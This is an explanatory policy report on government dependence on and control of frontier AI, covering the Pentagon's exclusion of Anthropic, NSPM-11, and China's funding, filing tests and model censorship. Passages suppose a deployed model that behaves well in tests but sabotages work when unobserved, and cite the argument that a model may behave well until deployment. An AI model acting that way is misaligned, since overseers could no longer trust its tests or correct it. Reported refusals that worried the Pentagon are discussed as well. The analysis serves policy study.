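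Johnson's forecast describes lock-in fairly well. Politicians can stop a campus that is still only an application, and Abbott did so despite his earlier promotion, the tax breaks and the federal loan for new power lines that had arrived a month before. Stopping a campus already under construction is much harder, and none of these governors proposed switching off a finished one.

The dispute was about how data centres are built and how they affect their neighbours. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Hinojosa said developers were "guzzling up all our water" and wanted a law requiring them to hire union labour and give up non-disclosure agreements. These terms would not restrict which AI models a developer could train.

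## Defence and intelligence agencies as customers

Unlike the terms that Hinojosa wanted for Texas, military contracts cover what an AI model may do, because the customer and the supplier have to agree on the tasks that soldiers and analysts may give it. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed with Anthropic over two such tasks. Within days of the start of a war with Iran, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's models, the only frontier models it was using for classified work.

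### How an agency comes to depend on a model

Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so someone has to install a copy of the model inside the network, and the government has to approve the company and test the model first. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model Anthropic offers by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with baseline results and with people's answers.

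Contractors build AI models into their own products. Palantir, a data company, used Claude in Maven, a system that helps American commanders sift intelligence and pick targets. To switch to another model, a contractor has to adjust and retest its software, and the Pentagon has to wait until that is done.

Staff also get used to a model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who rejects any work that staff have not run through AI at least once. Another official pays for Claude at home and uses it there to do four hours of government work in 20 minutes. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, could not yet run agents or connect to an inbox.

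In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and that summer it made agreements of the same size with Google, OpenAI and xAI. But on its classified networks it was "solely reliant on one model", according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He said this was a mistake with or without a dispute, because any supplier can fall behind.

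Officials gave conflicting estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude. President Trump wrote on 27 February 2026 that the government didn't need Anthropic's technology, but he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A Pentagon memo of 5 March allowed 180 days, until 1 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that the Palantir work had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On that schedule, replacing Claude would take roughly seven months, much less than the 18 months Anthropic had needed for its clearance. OpenAI's and xAI's existing Pentagon agreements probably helped.

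Michael was defending the decision and had reason to make the change sound easy. He said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic". According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), when an interviewer asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities", which leaves room for other uses.

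### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy, which lists what they may not do with Claude. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and kills its targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

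In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. On this view, a lawful use could still be unsafe. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

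The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do and that a company should not add its own limits. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belonged to the military, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Michael also had a practical complaint, testifying that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Commanders could hardly work that way in battle. But Rita Lin, the federal judge in San Francisco who wrote the *Order*, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in military decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

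On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

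Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designations. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here", but they never reached a deal.

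The contract was worth $200 million over two years. Each year's share was about a quarter of one percent of Anthropic's recent annual sales of roughly $40 billion. But Anthropic estimated that the wider ban could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company to ask what the ban meant for them. A government can therefore put far more pressure on a supplier than the size of its own purchases suggests, because so many other companies sell to the government.

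### Two laws and two rulings

A *supply chain risk* designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that could compromise its systems. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
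| Must the Pentagon show hostile intent? | Yes, according to the court | No, according to the majority |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Effect | An injunction blocks the government-wide ban and the wider ban on contractors | The Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its own supply chain |

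Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a hearing beforehand. She also found that it had misused the law, which Congress passed in response to fears of sabotage. Michael's memo justifying the designation had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic, which Lin thought rested mainly on the company's statements to the press. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

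The appeals court viewed much the same facts differently. In April it had refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation. They asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to the law firm Steptoe's commentary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had once refused to answer researchers at a government agency, and the Pentagon feared that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority also thought Anthropic's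 training methods alone could constrain the military, even though the company had no access to the models afterwards (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026).

The evidence of refusals was thin. The agency involved was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. But the majority's general worry applies to every frontier model, since nobody can guarantee that a model will always do as users ask. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

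Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third member of the panel, dissented. In her view, FASCSA requires malicious intent, as the other law does, and Anthropic had none. At the hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government."

The two rulings can both be right about their own statutes, because the statutes are worded differently, but they conflict on free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment, while the appeals court found no connection and attributed the decision to the failed contract talks.

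Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can order its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, but the rest of the government may buy Anthropic's products.

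### What NSPM-11 asks of suppliers

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were pending, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11; White House, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026). It replaced a memorandum President Biden issued in 2024. Trump justified moving faster by saying that competitors, presumably including China, were developing military AI with little regard for human oversight. Four of NSPM-11's provisions affect how an agency or a supplier could restrain a model.

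Agencies must make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". They had 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that staff could get the newest models from several suppliers. The aim was to close the gap between what the public can use and what the agencies can use.

They must also make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that people depend on for their missions, without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording is ambiguous. If the approval condition applies to the whole list, a supplier could keep an off switch and use it only with permission. If it applies only to modifying a system, the supplier could not keep an off switch at all.

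If a company has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, including its work as a subcontractor. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year if national security requires them, and must report each waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Officials evidently expected some suppliers to be hard to replace.

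The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines a steerable system as one whose internal behaviour people can shape towards a given set of objectives, and a controllable system as one that people can monitor and correct. Agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing models, and were to fund research on reliability and control where money allowed. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

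These standards partly support Anthropic's position. If Amodei is right that Claude cannot reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, Claude fails the memorandum's reliability test for that task, and an agency following the test strictly would not use it. The disagreement was over who would judge Claude's reliability, and the memorandum gives that power to the government.

### If a deployed model turned out to be misaligned

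Suppose a developer finds in its own lab that a model it has already delivered to a classified network behaves well in tests but sometimes sabotages work when it detects that nobody is checking. The developer cannot check whether the Pentagon's copy has done any harm, because it cannot see the prompts. It also cannot switch the copy off. That was already true of Claude Gov, and NSPM-11 would make it true of every AI system that agencies depend on for their missions, including any that run on a developer's own computers.

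The developer can warn the government about a model and offer a replacement. Claude models cannot be updated like ordinary software, so the developer would have to train a new model, and the Pentagon would have to test and approve it. But the old model had passed the Pentagon's tests, so officials would have little reason to trust the same tests for the new one.

The Pentagon could then keep using the model under closer supervision, confine it to unimportant work, switch to another supplier or stop using AI. NSPM-11 supports switching, since it calls for several suppliers and for systems that people can correct, but it sets no threshold at which an agency must stop using a model. Changing suppliers would not help if the fault came from a training method that every developer used, and commanders would be reluctant to give up AI altogether during a war.

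Developers might also hesitate to give the warning. The appeals court accepted that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm, so a company that reported a fault in its model would give the government a reason to exclude it. A single report would not amount to the repeated pattern that NSPM-11 requires for ending a contract, but the FASCSA designation did not require a pattern. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models when it urged the court in November not to rehear the case. However, a developer that hid a dangerous fault would be in far worse trouble if anyone found out, so most would probably report a serious one.

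Agencies have good reasons to deny a supplier an off switch. A hostile government could steal it, an employee could misuse it, and the company could use it to extract better terms. After Lin's ruling, the America First Policy Institute argued similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter technology can be a risk even without any intent to sabotage. But if the supplier has no off switch, only the government can halt a model inside its own networks, even when the developer is certain that something has gone wrong. A contract clause could address this by obliging the agency to suspend the model, or justify keeping it, within a fixed number of days of a serious warning. NSPM-11 does not prevent agencies from agreeing to such a clause.

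### Did the Pentagon punish restraint?

The dispute looks like a customer punishing a supplier for being careful. Anthropic said its product was not reliable enough for a particular use, and the government responded with measures far harsher than buying from someone else. In October, seventeen former national security officials, including Biden officials Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, urged the appeals court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to its being designated a supply chain risk. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider that threatened to cut off a government customer for unpaid bills would now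 count as a risk too.

Michael's explanation supports this reading. He told CNBC in November that Anthropic was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He said the company's terms ruled out weapons development and software for managing battles, a longer list than the two uses in the court record.

But OpenAI kept its Pentagon contracts while claiming similar limits. It said in July that the contracts allow neither mass domestic surveillance nor the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those limits are as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon did not object to the limits themselves, and Lin's explanation, that it was punishing criticism, looks stronger. If they are looser, Anthropic lost its place for insisting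 on stricter limits. Amodei took the second view and told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. The Pentagon may also have cared most about who would settle disputed cases. OpenAI has said that companies like it should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

Whichever explanation is right, the two restrictions covered how people may use a model, not whether the model itself was safe to run. A government could reject them and still halt a model that threatened its own forces.

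A more favourable reading is that the Pentagon's conduct is evidence that a government can stop even when it is dependent. It dropped the only frontier supplier on its classified networks within months, although a war had just begun and thousands of users and several contractors relied on the product. Having several suppliers, as Michael wants, would make the next such decision easier, because an agency with three models can withdraw one and carry on working. Officials who insist on controlling their tools might also react strongly to a model that escaped their control.

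The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with suppliers that offered similar capabilities and raised fewer objections. That does not show whether it would give up a capability for the sake of safety. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC.

Military testing could be a real restraint, because an agency needs no new law, court case or consent from the developer to refuse a model. Armed forces are used to rejecting equipment that fails its trials. But the testers belong to the same organisation that must provide new models without delay. They also face the problem Carlsmith described, that a model with its own aims has reason to behave well until its developers deploy it. A failed test would keep a model off one network, but the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

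### Mythos

The government was soon dealing with Anthropic again. On 7 April 2026, five weeks after Trump's order, Anthropic announced the limited release of Claude Mythos. It had already briefed senior officials in several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April. News outlets reported at the time that NASA and the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, had begun to use the model.

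Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and patching software flaws. An agency could sensibly keep a supplier out of its weapons while using its tools to protect its computers, since a model that searches for software flaws does not need to obey orders in battle, and engineers can check each flaw it reports. But the government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. In late August, two months after the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5, the government was still discussing uses of Mythos with Anthropic.

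The Pentagon could replace Claude because ChatGPT and Grok did much the same work. Officials thought Mythos had unusual skills, and to get them they were willing to deal with a supplier they had declared a danger to national security. An agency that found a serious fault in its ordinary chatbot could probably drop it within months, but it would find it much harder to drop a model that could do something no rival model could.

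## China: state promotion alongside political content controls

Chinese developers have much less room to dispute what their models may do than Anthropic, which could reject the Pentagon's terms and then sue the government. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China has first had to satisfy officials that the chatbot answers political questions acceptably. China therefore has an established procedure for keeping a model off the market, and has run it while promoting AI in factories, offices and the armed forces.

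### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its main AI strategy in July 2017. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, describes the strategy's aim as making China a global leader in AI by 2030. Its best-known figure, 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion), was a target for the size of the core AI industry by 2030, not a central government spending commitment.

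The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting people and companies to use AI. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the plan's targets as more than 70% "penetration" of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan does not define penetration, so officials might reach the targets by counting phones that come with an AI assistant. The State Council also told ministries to support computing clusters, government purchases and long-term state investment, but did not specify how much to spend.

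Under a companion plan for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), officials will choose 1,000 benchmark companies and promote three to five general-purpose models for deep use in factories. If several models do the same work, the government can withdraw one without stopping the factories.

China's national legislature adopted the five-year plan for 2026–2030 on 12 March 2026. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In Euclera's English translation, the government commits to studying the construction of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, buying computing services and exploring "pathways towards general AI". The mention of general AI is half a sentence in a list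 that also covers agents and industry-specific models, so it is weak evidence that China is racing towards general AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's *Forum* that American limits on chip exports are pushing Chinese policy towards getting more out of the compute the country already has.

The plan also prioritises what the Chinese military calls "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, unmanned systems and networked information, according to the defence publisher Janes. Few figures on the military's AI purchases are public. Georgetown researchers estimated from procurement records in 2021 that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. In 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. The Chinese military may be moving towards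 the kind of reliance that the Pentagon had on Claude, though a mention in a tender does not show that soldiers depend on a model.

### Central and local money

Announced sums for Chinese AI often mix central money, local money and money that officials hope other investors will add.

| Programme | Sum | Who provides it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National venture capital guidance fund (2025) | About 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) hoped for over 20 years | 100 billion yuan from the central government, the rest from local governments, state companies and private investors | Start-ups in many technologies |
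| Third national chip fund (2024) | 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) | The finance ministry holds about 17%, and state banks and local state companies hold most of the rest | Chips and the machines that make them |
| National AI fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | Mostly the third chip fund | AI companies |
| Beijing's city funds | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) over 15 years | The city | AI, robots, medicines and other industries |
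| Shanghai's vouchers (2025) | 1 billion yuan ($140 million) | The city | Computing time, use of models, and data |

Only the AI fund and the Shanghai vouchers are specifically for AI, and the AI fund's money is already part of the chip fund's total. The AI fund is worth about 1% of what the four largest American spenders planned to invest in 2026, and less than a sixth of the $53 billion Alibaba has announced for its own investment. Private companies pay for most frontier models in China, as they do in America.

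Local governments provide much of the remaining support. By late 2025 Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, which need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. These discounts help chipmakers at least as much as AI developers. Central officials worry about waste, and the five-year plan told local governments to avoid "overly future-oriented construction".

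How the funding is divided affects who would lose from a halt. A province that had subsidised a data centre would lose revenue, and its officials would lose a project that counted towards their careers. The central government, which would give the order, has little direct stake in any one model, but it would be more exposed through the state banks if a halt spread to the whole industry.

### Which services need permission

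The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the rules as an extension of China's internet censorship, in which companies censor content and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversees them.

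A developer usually goes through these steps:

1. It checks its training data and tests the model's answers, or hires someone else to do so.
2. It applies to the CAC's office in its province, which examines the documents and tries the model.
3. The central CAC reviews the application and, if it agrees, adds the service to a public list.

The law calls this *filing*, but companies that must file cannot launch until they have completed the process, so in practice it is a licensing system. The CAC reported that 238 services completed it in 2024. Another 105 products built on models that had already passed only had to register with a provincial office.

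The filing requirement covers services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means most public chatbots. Research is exempt, as is any use that does not offer a service to the mainland public. A bank can therefore run an unfiled model for its own staff, and a laboratory can train and study one.

The CAC's draft of April 2023 had no such exemption and would have required companies to ensure that AI output was true and accurate. Six other agencies, including the economic planning agency and the industry ministry, joined the CAC in issuing the final version, which was milder and added promises to support innovation. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August. The approval requirement delayed Baidu by months, though officials approved the first group of models within about two weeks of the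 rules taking effect.

### The test and its pass marks

GB/T 45654-2025, the standard that sets out the tests, took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which companies are formally free to ignore, but it is meant to support filing. Some of the companies that take the tests, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud, helped to draft it.

According to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and testers must draw at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and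 heroes, so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse all questions about China.

The standard also bars developers from using a training data source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". They must manually check at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96% of those must be acceptable. They must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

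Eight of the 31 risks concern socialist values and public order, and nine concern discrimination. Each of these 17 needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14, which include copyright infringement and defamation, needs at least 20. These minimums total 1,130 questions, three quarters of them for the first 17 risks. The list includes "endangering national security" and promoting terrorism, which a tester could stretch to cover instructions for a weapon, but it does not name cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

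The pass mark also reflects the test's purpose. A model could pass after giving prohibited answers to 100 of 1,000 questions. That may be tolerable for embarrassing political remarks, since other filters can catch some of them, but it would be reckless for a model that might help someone make a virus or try to escape its operators' control. CSET also doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models rapidly.

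### Where officials can stop a model

Later rules have added duties that apply after launch. Since September 2025, developers and platforms have had to label AI-generated content with both visible marks and marks hidden in the file. These labels make AI content easier for the authorities to trace without stopping anyone from using a model.

Rules on "human-like" services, such as AI companions and virtual partners, took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, but not work assistants, customer service, education or scientific research. Providers must not offer virtual partners to minors, and must remind dependent users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If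 a user appears suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A provider that finds a major safety risk must act, for example by restricting or suspending the service.

The authorities can order a service to close, but fines are at most 200,000 yuan, about $30,000. App stores have to check that a companion app has completed its assessment before they list it. For a large company, losing its place in the app stores would matter far more than the fine.

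| Stage | Check in advance | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None | The developer may have to account for its data later |
| Research and internal use | None under the 2023 rules; since 2026, ethics review of some projects | Ethical risks, including effects on behaviour, emotions and health |
| Launch of a public chatbot | Filing with the CAC | Answers, refusals, training data and protection of users |
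| Launch of a companion service | A separate safety assessment, repeated at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Dependence, minors, older users and emergencies |
| After launch | None, but officials can order changes or suspend the service | Complaints, incidents and enforcement campaigns |

In one such campaign, from April to July 2025, the CAC reported that the start-up Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of political and pornographic content.

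Promotion and control seldom conflict because they mostly concern different uses of AI. The government wants models in factories, laboratories and offices, where the rules on public speech mostly do not apply. It also blocks ChatGPT, so a Chinese company waiting for approval does not lose customers at home to OpenAI, and its Chinese competitors have to wait too.

The CAC's review before public launch would do little to prevent an accident with a frontier model. By the time a developer files, it has already trained the model, may have used it internally for months, and may also have published the weights abroad. The CAC could refuse the launch, but there is no publicly known case of it doing so for fear that a model would escape its operators' control.

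### What censorship does to the models

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while the American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some of the answers were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

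The gaps shrank on less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology did not cause them. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu warn that this does not prove the rules caused the refusals, since ChatGLM also had academic origins.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated political censorship from general caution by changing one detail of a request at a time. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They also refused to help mobilise people more often than they refused to help with criticism, even when the rally was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research had found the same pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often allowed criticism but removed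 calls to gather.

Censorship varies between companies. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), which audited DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics, found that the company's online service sometimes replaced an answer with the error message "Content Exists Risk". That filter is part of the service, so it does not affect users who run the published model on another computer. Other restrictions are part of the model itself, but Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 sensitive prompts in *R1dacted* (2025). This count does not include answers that repeated the official view. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all six Chinese models failed a ten-question test about Taiwan's status. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 0 in Chinese, while an earlier DeepSeek model had scored 5.

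Outsiders have removed much of the censorship from R1, and their versions provide the best evidence of how it affects the model's capabilities. These versions kept R1's reasoning ability and largely kept its benchmark scores, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). The political restrictions therefore seem to have little to do with a model's skill at mathematics or programming. However, these versions cannot show how good R1 would have been if DeepSeek had never had to filter its data or use engineers' time on compliance.

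Censorship can also do damage outside politics. R1 may stop reasoning step by step when part of a question is sensitive. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests and 27% when told the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had intended this.

Refusing political topics such as Tiananmen can also make a model look safer than it is to an evaluator who counts refusals. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with propaganda, added 50 factual claims critical of the Chinese government. It found that political censorship accounted for part of the apparent caution of models from two Chinese developers.

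### The Ant Group listing

China's leaders give up little by imposing content controls, so the controls are weak evidence of whether they would sacrifice something valuable. The halted listing of Ant Group is stronger evidence. Ant, an affiliate of Alibaba, ran the payment service Alipay and arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. It was due to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, in a sale that would have raised more than $34 billion, a record at the time, and valued the company at about $313 billion. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, criticised Chinese financial regulators in a public speech. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing.

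The government had a respectable reason to intervene. Ant kept only about 2% of the loans it arranged on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. Draft rules published on the day of Ma's summons would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of such loans. But regulators had known about Ant's business for years, and the timing suggests Ma's speech mattered too.

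Regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in April 2021 for abusing its market position. They ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York that summer, and fined it about $1.2 billion a year later. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry. It also stopped approving new video games for about nine months. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in value. Alibaba's shares fell by about 80% between October 2020 and October 2022, partly because of the slowing economy and pandemic lockdowns.

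State bodies also took stakes of about 1% in units of ByteDance and Alibaba. These "golden shares" can carry a board seat and a say over content. The state would lose little money on stakes this small if it ordered a halt, and a board seat would make the order easier to enforce. The US government's stake in Intel, by contrast, came without a board seat.

The government began to ease the campaign in March 2022, when Vice-Premier Liu He promised to finish it quickly and support the markets. Officials resumed approving video games the next month and praised technology companies at the end of the year, when growth was weak and many young people were out of work. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant. That July, regulators fined Ant about $1 billion, and the company offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, a quarter of its value in 2020. In February 2025 President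 Xi Jinping met Ma and other entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's founder, and encouraged them to invest.

The episode shows that China's leaders can stop a celebrated company within days and accept enormous losses. They would easily have the power to halt a model. They relented when growth suffered, which fits Lindblom's argument that governments depend on private investment.

But hardly any foreign rivals stood to gain. Ant's customers could use Tencent's payment app or a Chinese bank, and Uber had sold its Chinese business to Didi in 2016. No foreign company was waiting to take over the tutoring market. The leaders also largely left alone chipmakers and other industries they considered strategic. Some critics argue that the campaign weakened the companies that would soon try to catch up with ChatGPT, but the leaders were already easing the campaign when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November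 2022.

A case from 2025 comes closer to the choice a sponsoring state in a race would face. That September, the CAC told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, having earlier questioned whether another Nvidia chip was secure. Chinese developers were already short of compute, so the order probably slowed some of them while American companies carried on. The government accepted slower progress to reduce the country's dependence on American suppliers. This shows some willingness to lose ground in the race, but the aim was a stronger position later, not preventing an accident.

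### Loss of control in official documents

Chinese officials discuss the danger that people could lose control of AI. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national standards committee in September 2024, mentioned the possibility of AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as more like a declaration of goals and principles.

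The second version, published on 15 September 2025, adds a principle on preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai, called the change a "major leap", according to the state newspaper China Daily. In a commentary on the CAC's website, he wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. According to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework's "loss of control" includes the risk that know-how for missiles and weapons of mass destruction could spread to people who should not have it, which is a separate problem from an AI system resisting its operators.

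The framework has no penalties. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a project that tracks Chinese standards for European industry, describes the framework's contents as technical recommendations. Documents with more authority are vaguer about loss of control or omit it. The safety clause of the AI Plus plan covers black-box models, hallucinations and biased algorithms, and calls for monitoring and emergency response. The five-year plan promises risk management throughout an AI system's life and research into how models work internally (interpretability). An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, requires the state to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision of AI, but does not define what would count as too dangerous.

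The CAC's filing test constrains developers most directly, but its 31 risks do not include loss of control. TC260, the committee that published the framework, is also responsible for the test standard and could add questions about weapons, or tests of whether a model obeys a shutdown instruction, without a new law. These additions would still apply only to models that companies wanted to offer to the Chinese public, and only after training.

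## Governments that both promote and regulate the same technology

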